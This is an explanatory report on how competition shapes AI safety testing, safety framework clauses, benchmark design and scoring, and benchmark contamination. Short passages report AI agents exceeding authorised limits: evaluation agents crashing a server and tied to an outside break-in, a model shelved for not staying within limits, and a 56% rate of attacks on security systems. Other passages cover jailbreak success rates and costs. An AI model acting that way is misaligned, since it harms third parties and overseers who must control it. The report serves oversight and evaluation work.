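A penalty above 1 for cutting tests short makes full testing the better choice. With a penalty of 1.5, a developer that cuts tests short gets 2.5 against a careful rival and 0.5 against a careless one, while one that tests fully gets 3 and 1. A developer will also consider its chance of being caught, so if outsiders discover only one shortened test in four, the penalty has to be above 4.

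The game leaves out reputation and liability, either of which could provide such a penalty. Customers may prefer a developer with a good safety record. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a company that recognises a risk and later weakens its protections would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The game also leaves out harm to the developer. If shortening a test raises the chance of a serious accident by five percentage points, and the developer would lose more than 20 points in such an accident, it should test fully even if its rival does not.

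Companies also compete again with every new model. Suppose each tests fully until the other cuts testing short, and from then on always cuts its own short too. A developer then gets 3 in every round if it keeps testing fully, or 4 once and 2 in every later round if it cuts testing short. Full testing is the better choice if the developer values the next round more than 50% as much as the present one. If its rival takes two rounds to notice the shortened test, that threshold rises to about 71%. Repeated competition therefore encourages full testing most when companies can quickly see how thoroughly their rivals test, which they mostly learn from published reports.

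*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses a more detailed race, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability *s*. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

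When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of the *n* teams chooses a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. With μ = 1 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If μ stays at 1 but enmity is only 0.5, two teams both choose full safety and the risk disappears.

If the same two teams with an enmity of 0.5 know each other's capability, the chance of disaster rises from 0 to about 42%. The leading team then takes only as much care as its lead allows. It sets its safety level, *s*, to its lead divided by the enmity, *e*, so a team that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of just 0.2. AI companies can see roughly how close their rivals are from public capability scores, so publishing these scores might make the race more dangerous. In the repeated game, knowing how carefully a rival tests makes the race safer,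 because companies can respond when the rival shortens a test.

Armstrong and his co-authors assume one race with one winner, whereas today's developers release many AI systems and share the market. The race model is better for showing which conditions make a race dangerous than for estimating the risk from any actual company.

### How long testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time for safety testing. According to The Decoder's summary, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had six months for GPT-4 and only days for o3. The Financial Times's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who thought the company should have been growing more cautious.

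The claims about testing time and motive rely on unnamed people, eight of them according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). It is easier to check whether OpenAI kept its commitment to test for misuse with specially trained versions of its models. Its safety report on o3-mini gives such a result only for GPT-4o, an older and less capable model. This is stronger evidence than the number of days spent testing, because extra training is one of the main ways to bring out a model's full ability.

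OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had balanced speed and thoroughness well. Four days after the newspaper's report, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said that the company could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that its evaluations had to keep up.

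Under the new rules in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, every covered model takes automated tests, and scores above a level fixed in advance indicate that it may have reached a threshold. If a model scores below that level, the Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, may decide that it doesn't need a "deep dive" by experts. Skipping the deep dive saves a lot of time, but it is safe only if the automated tests rarely miss a dangerous model. OpenAI could check how often they do by ordering deep dives on a random sample of the models that pass.

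Automation makes "six months" and "days" hard to compare, because a computer can run overnight what once took a team weeks. It helps less with elicitation, where testers learn from one round how to improve the next. In the earlier example, a model that could complete 60 of 100 hacking tasks scored only 45 in a hurried test, against a threshold of 50. If each round of testing takes three working days, and each further round closes a third of the gap between the model's score and 60, the model reaches the threshold in the second round. A team with five days has time for only one round, so it reports that the model is below the threshold.

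Outside testers described the same pressure in July 2026. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some of them, also unnamed, report having days instead of weeks to study a model before release. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributes the short windows and limited access to the fact that companies give access voluntarily, so evaluators have to keep the companies' goodwill.

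Researchers told Axios that they often share one connection to a model, with capped usage. The cap can matter as much as the number of days allowed for testing. To rule out a success rate above 1% on each of ten tasks, an evaluator needs 299 straight failures per task, or 2,990 runs in total. If the connection allows 500 runs a day and five organisations share it equally, each needs 30 days.

Good tests are also becoming expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cybersecurity benchmark built on unpublished flaws. Such flaws cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. OpenAI used 20 flaws in its own fresh test of Astra, and a set of that size would cost $1 million to $2 million at those prices.

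These reports, together with SecureBio's four days with Astra, are fairly good evidence that outsiders often get only days to test a model. They are weaker evidence that competition is the reason, because a developer that releases small updates more often may reasonably test each one for less time. But that explanation does not fit Astra, which was the first model OpenAI placed at its "Critical" level and so a poor candidate for a shorter test.

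Apollo Research wants outside testing to start earlier so that evaluators can catch dangers during training. This would also ease the time pressure, because evaluators could do much of their work before the company had a launch date to meet.

### Late and partial reports

A developer can also save effort, and avoid embarrassment, by publishing less. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to users in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. A late card may contain everything a reader needs, but it comes after people have started using the model, too late for anyone outside the company to question the decision before release.

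Other reports are published on time but are incomplete. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) compared what companies had reported about models up to early 2025. Only OpenAI, for its model o1, gave detailed results from both before and after adding safeguards. Anthropic reported the abilities of "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without defining the term, and gave no results with safeguards on. Google reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on. Meta stated only that it had not detected a meaningful increase in what malicious users could do with Llama 3.1, and the Chinese company DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1.

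Bowen and colleagues ran an experiment that shows why readers need both halves. They gave four released models multiple-choice chemistry questions that were related to weapons but harmless enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests and counted how often the models complied.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests fulfilled |
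|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

The first column alone does not distinguish o1 from GPT-4o, which was far more willing to help. If only the second column is considered, o1 looks like Gemini 1.5 Pro, although o1 would be more dangerous if someone broke through its safeguards or stole the model. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so the first column is a substitute for a proper capability test. They present the exercise as a demonstration, not a safety evaluation of the four models.

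Reporting has improved since then at two of these companies. For their 2026 models, Anthropic and OpenAI describe both dangerous capabilities and how well safeguards performed, including unflattering figures such as GPT-5.6 Sol's 56% rate of attacks on surrounding security systems. Publishing such a figure puts a developer at a disadvantage against rivals that never ran the test, because journalists can quote it against the developer. A missing result therefore doesn't show that a model would have done well on the test.

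In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the capability results and its reasoning for a release. The promise covers only "major deployments", and the company may redact or summarise what it publishes. If a test result is missing from a report, the company may therefore have not run the test, disliked the result, or withheld details that would help an attacker. A developer can remove most of this doubt with little effort by listing every test it ran and saying which results it withheld and why.

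### Promises that depend on rivals

Several developers have written competition directly into their safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit research organisation, found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published frameworks in October 2025 compared their own risk with that of competitors' models. The clauses differ considerably:

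| Framework | What a rival has to do | What the developer may then do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Develop or release a model at the "High" or "Critical" level without comparable safeguards | Adjust the safeguards it requires for that risk | Confirm the facts rigorously, find no meaningful increase in overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival |
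| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 | Pass a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the US government to regulate |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Follow the strict measures that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry | Commit to those measures as well | Be confident that the other relevant developers are following them |
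| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Offer a similarly capable public model with weaker security | Adjust its own security level | None in the clause |
| Meta, February 2025 | Offer a model that already makes the same catastrophe possible | Treat its own model as below the critical threshold | None, because the comparison is part of the threshold |

OpenAI's reason is that a rival's unprotected model raises the danger to everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. Google DeepMind similarly argues that some protections have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. The February 2025 version of its framework went further and made adoption of its protocols depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The company removed that line in September.

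Meta's wording had the most far-reaching effect. Its 2025 framework counted a model as critical only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Once a rival had released an equally dangerous model, Meta's would no longer have counted as critical, so no safeguard would have applied and Meta would have had none to relax. In a later version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the test is whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a threat. This is a better test because two models can contribute to the same attack.

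#### Anthropic's change of approach

Anthropic committed in its earlier policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place in time, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

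In the July text, Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic writes that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

This argument is reasonable. The payoffs in the game measure what is good for the companies, and a developer that stops alone does not necessarily make the world safer. But it is hard to judge whether a developer's presence at the frontier does more good than its models do harm, and Anthropic would be making that judgment with a great deal of money at stake. The July text also overstates how firm the earlier policy was. It says Anthropic had committed to protections regardless of what other developers did, although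 version 2.2 already allowed the company to lower them if a rival fell short.

In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it. This freedom gives a rival much less reason to hold back than a commitment to pause would. Anthropic still intends to maintain or improve its existing protections against known chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do.

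#### Whether the comparison can work

A developer can honestly use a clause like OpenAI's only if it establishes that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would not meaningfully increase the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this. Developers struggle to measure their own models, as the disputes over CB-2 showed, and they know much less about a competitor's. They also have a commercial reason to believe the competitor is careless.

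The last condition is the hardest to meet. Even if a terrorist could use the rival's model, he may not know about it or may find it hard to run. He could also combine two models with different strengths. For accidents, such as harmful medical advice, the total damage grows with the number of people who use poorly protected models. For loss of control, Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing it. If the risks are independent, two such models carry a combined risk of almost 2%, and six carry nearly 6%, though each company could truthfully describe its own contribution as small.

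OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival limits how far it can weaken its safeguards, but still lets them fall almost to the level of the weakest company. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 60%, OpenAI could drop to 61% and still keep that part of its promise. Preventing that drop would depend on its other condition, that overall risk does not meaningfully increase, and OpenAI itself decides what is meaningful.

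Rivals' conduct can also influence OpenAI's decisions when OpenAI does not invoke the clause. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group is to consider the baseline risk from other companies' dangerous models when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The duty to announce an adjustment does not cover this judgement, but OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases. Readers of a system card should therefore check whether the argument for release mentions what competitors already offer.

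### Why developers have delayed or paused

Several developers have delayed releases, which none would do if the simple game described the industry completely. OpenAI (2025) states that its board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that it had formally requested a delay twice and that its questions had delayed other models too. He said the committee had met no pushback.

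Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes this testimony and finds it encouraging. It adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows when the two delays happened or what prompted them. The committee is made up of part-time board members, and the group found no public evidence that it has its own staff. The testimony shows that the committee can delay a release, but not whether it did so because of test results, unfinished safeguards or something else.

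The clearest case of a test result slowing a developer down is from 2026. OpenAI paused some training and evaluation work after its tests suggested in August that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level.

OpenAI attributed the two-week training pause it announced on 18 August to both the preliminary finding about Astra and the July break-in at Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the break-in had forced the company to pause training and called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", Axios reported.

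OpenAI's earlier conduct suggests that the public incident mattered more than the internal warnings that came before it. Not For Private Gain, drawing on the company's own disclosures, recounts that OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to the evaluation on 27 June and advised that they did not need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI fixed it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. After an outside victim told the public and the police about the later incident, OpenAI stopped training for two weeks. The later events were also much more serious, so publicity does not explain the whole difference in response.

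The framework had not prepared OpenAI well for the decision. In April 2025 the company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model became "Critical". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it was still rewriting the framework in August, after the finding about Astra. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was therefore improvising safeguards it should have specified beforehand. When the group published its criticism in September, OpenAI had restarted its largest training run and announced that it would release Astra soon, but had not updated the framework.

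OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that tests influence releases. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had dropped the model's planned October release because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. OpenAI found this problem itself rather than learning of it from an outside victim. But it made the decision two months after the Hugging Face incident, when politicians and journalists were watching closely, and it might have judged the same result more leniently a year earlier.

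Most of these decisions therefore followed a test result, an incident or both, and the incidents made the test results harder to ignore. In the game's terms, OpenAI learned from the break-in that the harm to itself could be larger than the point it gained by moving fast. Companies that have had no such incident may still estimate that harm as close to zero.

Many people in the industry want governments to change the incentives for every company. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development, and acknowledged that competitive pressure prevents any one company from slowing down alone. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, rejected a pause on the grounds that China would not join it, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

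A developer that wants both itself and its rivals to test fully should welcome a rule that penalises any of them for cutting tests short. Alex Bores, a New York legislator and a critic of the industry, points out that OpenAI has worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory third-party audits, including one in Massachusetts. A company can support regulation in general and still have good objections to a particular bill. It would be easier to believe that this is OpenAI's position if it published the mandatory audit requirements it would accept.

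## How a shared safety benchmark is built and scored

Buyers cannot easily compare two models by reading their developers' reports, because each developer picks its own tests. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018 when they introduced the Stanford benchmark *HELM Safety*. Evaluations of the leading models of March 2024 used only 12 of them.

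Shared benchmarks are meant to solve this problem, and AILuminate, from MLCommons, is a well-documented example. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that 109 models have been benchmarked across all versions. AILuminate's main benchmark for chatbots is still Safety v1.0, and a draft Jailbreak v0.5 adds attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have taken part in the working group. Their involvement makes the industry more likely to accept the results, but it also means that companies being tested help write the benchmark.

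### Hazards and prompts

Version 1.0 tests a general-purpose chatbot with one written request at a time. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, sort its 12 hazards into three groups:

- Physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
- Nonphysical: nonviolent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate and privacy.
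- Contextual, meaning harmful only in some settings: sexual content and specialised advice.

For crimes and weapons, a chatbot may give information but may not "enable, encourage, or endorse" the act. It can describe a bank robbery, or write a scene in which one robber urges another on. It can also repeat common knowledge, as a search engine would, unless the user shows malicious intent. An answer that turns public facts into a plan of action counts as a violation.

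The rule for specialised advice is much looser. Medical, legal, financial or electoral advice passes if it comes with a disclaimer. Raters do not check whether the advice is correct, so a chatbot that recommends the wrong dose of a drug would pass if it added "consult a doctor".

MLCommons hired three suppliers to write the prompts. The design calls for half to represent a naive user who asks outright for something harmful, and half a user who knows a little about AI safety and offers an excuse, such as being a safety researcher. Neither user is an expert who studies each refusal and adjusts the next attempt. Fifteen volunteers each checked 30 to 50 prompts for realism, at most 750 in total.

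MLCommons randomly divided the English benchmark's 24,000 prompts into a practice set and an official set, each with 1,000 prompts per hazard. It publishes a tenth of the practice set and provides the rest on request. It keeps the official set secret so developers cannot train their models on it.

The secrecy is incomplete because MLCommons tests some models through the developer's own online service, which means the secret prompts pass through the developer's servers. Ghosh and colleagues list this among the ways the benchmark could fail, in a questionnaire that was an early version of BenchRisk, a catalogue of benchmark weaknesses. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) traces that catalogue to problems that the makers of AILuminate's predecessor found in their own work. MLCommons also holds some prompts in reserve. If a model does much better on the old official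 prompts than on the reserve ones, it has probably learned the test.

### Scoring by judge models

An official run produces 12,000 answers, too many for people to read each time. AILuminate therefore uses several AI models, called judge models, to label each answer as violating or not. Using several judges reduces the risk that scores are biased towards models from one judge's own developer. To train the judges, MLCommons hired two companies to label a sample of answers. Three raters labelled each answer, and the majority decided the final label.

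MLCommons keeps the exact judges and the rule for combining their votes secret. A developer with a copy could use it to block every answer the judges would flag, and so get a perfect score without a perfectly safe model. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from measuring how often the judges are wrong. Ghosh and colleagues consider the judges' mistakes the largest source of error they have seen. They tuned the judges to miss as few violations as possible, which led the judges to wrongly flag many clean answers.

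Those false flags can hide real progress. Suppose a judge catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of clean answers. If a model's true violation rate is *v*, the judge reports 0.95*v* + 0.02(1 − *v*). On 12,000 answers, two models would get these results:

| True violation rate | Violations caught | Clean answers wrongly flagged | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 114 of 120 | about 238 of 11,880 | 2.93% |
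| 0.5% | 57 of 60 | about 239 of 11,940 | 2.47% |

The safer model commits half as many violations, but its reported violation rate is only about one sixth lower. Clean answers far outnumber violations, so most flags are false positives for both models.

Anyone who knows the judge's error rates can correct the score by subtracting 0.02 and dividing by 0.93, but a small error in the false-flag rate can change the result a lot. If the judge really flags 2.5% of clean answers rather than 2%, a reported 2.93% means a true rate of 0.46%, not 1%. Estimating a 2% false-flag rate to within half a percentage point would require people to check about 3,000 clean answers. A benchmark's maker should do this and publish both error rates next to the scores, because small differences between models are hard to interpret without them.

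### Turning violations into grades

AILuminate's score is the percentage of answers that the judges flag. MLCommons divides it by the score of a reference system and turns the result into a grade. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists grades for 15 systems in English, all of them built on models from 2024:

| Grade | Violating answers | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% of all answers, whatever the reference | None |
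| Very Good | Up to half the reference rate | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 2 9B, Phi 3.5 MoE |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi 3.5 Mini, Ministral 8B with moderation, Mistral Large with moderation |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | Ministral 8B, Mistral Large |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | OLMo 7B |

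MLCommons sets the reference score using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It takes the two that do best on the benchmark and uses the worse of their scores. At least two small open models therefore always get "Good" or better, however many violations they commit. The standard for "Good" should rise as these models improve.

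A grade of "Good" can cover a high rate of violations. The report on GPT-4o mini in MLCommons' *English (US) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)* shows the scale for each hazard. For indiscriminate weapons, "Good" covers violation rates from 12.2% to 36.6% of answers. The true rates are probably lower, because the judges flag too many answers as violations, but few buyers would expect "Good" to include rates anywhere near these.

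The problem is worse when the reference is weak. In an early Chinese trial, MLCommons' *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 0.5 Zh Cn Practice Ensemble*, a system was rated "Good" for weapons if between 29.8% and 89.5% of its answers were violations. The reference rate was about 60%, and a "Poor" rating required more than three times that, or about 180%, so no system could have received one. MLCommons labels this trial as unfinished and hides the names of the systems. An absolute limit for each grade, like the one for "Excellent", would prevent such results.

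Dividing by the reference only partly corrects for judge error. Ghosh and colleagues argue that it substantially reduces the effect, since the judges flag too many of the reference's answers as well, but false flags add nearly the same amount to both scores and so pull the ratio towards 1. If the reference violates in 2% of answers and a model in 0.5%, the true ratio is 0.25, which earns "Very Good". The judge in the example above would flag 3.86% and 2.47% of answers, a ratio of 0.64, and the model would get only "Good". The effect is smaller when violations are common. For example, with true rates of 24% and 6%, the ratio rises only from 0.25 to 0.31.

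The "Excellent" grade doesn't depend on the reference, so nothing offsets the judge's false flags. With the judge in the example, a model with no violations would get a 2% violation rate, 20 times the 0.1% limit. Ghosh and colleagues warn that the margin of error on a result can span several grades.

### Other designs

HELM Safety combines five existing benchmarks and adds no new prompts. Its first version covered 24 models and six kinds of risk, including fraud, harassment and deception. One of the five benchmarks has only 100 blunt requests, so each answer changes its score by one percentage point. Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* marks that component as saturated, which usually means the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them.

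AIR-Bench, also from Stanford, takes its risk categories from government regulations and company policies. According to Stanford AIMS's *AIR-Bench 2024*, it has 7,723 items and allows intermediate scores for partly safe answers. Each model's score is an average between 0 and 1 that doesn't depend on a reference system, so it doesn't change when other models improve. Stanford AIMS marks AIR-Bench as saturated too. But in the October 2025 results that the Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades companies, used, scores ranged from 0.93 for GPT-5 to 0.40 for xAI's Grok 4, so the benchmark could still identify weak models even if it could no longer rank the strongest.

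AILuminate counts only violations, so a chatbot that refused every request would get "Excellent" if the judge were accurate. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that also measures whether models answer harmless requests. The index combines four public evaluations with a new one that tests whether common tricks can get around a model's refusals. This is more useful to buyers than a count of violations alone, because they need a chatbot that is safe and also answers harmless requests.

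Benchmarks for agents need a different scoring method, because an agent can delete files or attack a server while writing polite text. The scorer has to check what the agent did and what state it left the test environment in. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in how leading models behave as agents, with open-weight models doing worst. MLCommons is still developing its own standard for agents.

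### Whether the score measures safety

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues' *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains that the idea comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to test things they could not observe directly, such as personality. A model's safety cannot be observed directly either.

Bean and colleagues distinguish several checks of a benchmark. One is face validity, which means that the test looks reasonable at first sight. AILuminate passes this check because a chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent is plainly unsafe. Another is content validity, which means that the tasks cover every important part of what is being measured. AILuminate does less well on this check, since it leaves out long conversations, bias, wrong medical advice and expert attackers. Its grades measure how well a chatbot resists simple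 harmful requests, which is only part of safety.

Other checks compare scores on the test with scores on other tests. They should correlate when the tests measure similar things (convergent validity) but not when they measure different things (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) proposes checking both with a latent factor model. In its simplest form, this model treats each benchmark score as a hidden quality of the AI model, multiplied by a weight for that benchmark, plus an error. If several safety benchmarks share a hidden factor that mathematics and coding tests lack, they probably measure something those tests don't. If one factor explains all the scores, the safety benchmarks largely measure general capability.

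Ren and colleagues had raised this worry two years earlier in *Safetywashing* (2024). They compared safety scores with general capability across dozens of models and found that many safety benchmarks correlated highly with both capability and the computing power used in training. A developer could then raise its safety score just by training a bigger model and present the ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to. If the correlation were 0.9, for example, differences in capability would account for 81% of the variation in safety scores (0.9 squared).

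Some later results do not fit that pattern. On AILuminate, Gemma 2 9B got "Very Good", while Llama 3.1 405B, which is 45 times larger, got "Good", the same grade as the 8-billion-parameter version. On AIR-Bench, Grok 4 was one of the most capable of the eight models and had the lowest score. Scores on both benchmarks depend heavily on whether the developer has trained the model to refuse, and a developer can neglect that training at any level of capability. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also describes studies in which training that improved one quality, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made others worse. That would be surprising if general capability improved all of them together.

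These examples are a good reason to check the correlation for each benchmark separately. They do not refute Ren and colleagues, who wrote only of "many" benchmarks, and a handful of models is weak evidence against a correlation across dozens.

A model can also score well on safety because it is less capable. In a pilot test with images, MLCommons found that some open models seemed "safe by accident" because they had misunderstood the request. A more capable successor might understand the same request and comply, and so score lower even if its developer had trained it with equal care.

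### What a single score leaves out

AILuminate counts every violation equally. A model can earn "Excellent" if fewer than 12 of its 12,000 answers are violations. The overall grade would be the same whether those answers were legal tips without a disclaimer or working instructions for a chemical weapon. The separate grades for each hazard would show the difference, but within the weapons category a vague hint still counts as much as full instructions.

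Averages also hide differences between hazards. On AIR-Bench, GPT-5 averaged 0.93 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.90, but GPT-5 led by 0.98 to 0.81 on system and operational risks, while Claude led by 0.88 to 0.83 on content safety. A buyer should check the category closest to the intended use before the average.

A test of this size will usually miss rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one in 100,000 harmful requests, the chance of seeing at least one such answer in 12,000 test requests is about 11%. If users sent a million such requests a day, the model would give about ten dangerous answers daily. Even if one appeared in the test, a judge that wrongly flags 2% of safe answers would also raise about 240 false alarms, making the dangerous answer hard to find.

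Attackers who adapt are a bigger problem, because they deliberately look for the rare failures. Even under fixed attacks, 35 of the 39 systems in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* got a lower grade than in ordinary use, six of them by two grades, and none did better than "Good". MLCommons didn't name the systems, so buyers can't use the results to choose a model.

A fixed list of attacks still understates what a persistent attacker can do. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval improved its prompts after each attempt, and their success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Techniques that worked on one model often failed on another, so a fixed list may also rank models in the wrong order. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) instead measures how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological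 or cyber attacks. Breaking the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. An evaluator can compare a price with what a real attacker could afford, which makes it easier to interpret than a grade.

The grade also depends on the system around the model. Mistral Large got "Fair" on its own and "Good" with output moderation, a filter that checks answers before the user sees them. A company that downloads the model and leaves out the filter gets the "Fair" version. MLCommons requires developers who advertise a grade to keep the system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives), parameters and safety features used in the test. A business that adds its own system prompt to a graded chatbot is running a system that MLCommons has not tested.

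## How competition distorts benchmark scores and leaderboards

A high benchmark score helps sell a model, and a developer can sometimes get a high score without building a better model. It can train on the test questions, submit many variants and publish the best, pick a test setup that suits its model, or report only the benchmarks where its model does well. The best evidence for all four practices comes from capability benchmarks, which test skills such as coding or conversation, and only part of that evidence applies to safety.

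### Training on the test

A model trained on a benchmark's questions and answers can recall the answers instead of working them out. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes this from training on similar questions, which developers can do without using the test itself. In either case, the score drops when someone changes the questions slightly, but a model trained on the test may also reproduce text from it that was not in the prompt.

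The researchers checked whether four base models, which have been through only the first stage of training, would reproduce benchmark questions. They gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved a problem from the coding benchmark HumanEval, then wrote out the next four problems in order, with their official solutions and a spelling mistake from the original. Across all its runs, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval, compared with 9% for DeepSeek's model. When the researchers marked every reproduced question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first to last among the four models.

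That correction cuts ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100% to 3.66%, which is surely far below what the model could score on fresh problems. The leak is therefore more certain than the new ranking. A check that finds no leak is not conclusive either, because a model can learn from a test without reproducing it word for word.

A finished model's output can also suggest that it was exposed to a benchmark during training. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and hidden tests check four vocal ranges that the instructions never mention. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro included all four ranges. It could have known them from general musical knowledge, since textbooks list choral ranges. But the model stated hidden rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor did so in only one. An earlier experiment described in the paper is harder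 to attribute to general knowledge, because researchers edited a task to contradict a hidden rule and the model kept following the old rule.

#### The two SWE-bench audits

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems taken from real bug reports in open-source software. The model writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether it works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Experienced engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name missing from the problem description, and others checked for features it didn't include.

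Those faults affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, and even a very capable model should fail most of them without prior knowledge of what the tests require. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case its reasoning included a detail from the software's release notes about a parameter that the hidden tests required. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the 6 points by which the best score in the industry had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

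OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three could reproduce original fixes or exact details for some of them, and Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID number. The problems come from public code that many developers use for training, so these results don't prove that anyone cheated. But a developer that filters the problems out of its training data will score lower relative to rivals that don't.

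OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Engineers counted 249 faulty tasks, or 34.1%. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the fault they chose most often was a weak test that lets incomplete fixes pass. The other faulty tasks, about 25% of the benchmark, mostly make correct work fail, so a model without inside knowledge or lucky guesses should score little above 75%. The best models had reached 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. Once the faulty tasks are known, anyone can check for scores above what a perfect but honest solver could get, which are a sign of trouble.

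*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* also audited the whole set and found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The maintainers did not reply when these findings were reported to them.

### Publishing the best of many variants

Chatbot Arena is a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The votes produce a ranking like the one in chess. Willison (2025) writes in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that investors now use this ranking to judge investments worth billions of dollars.

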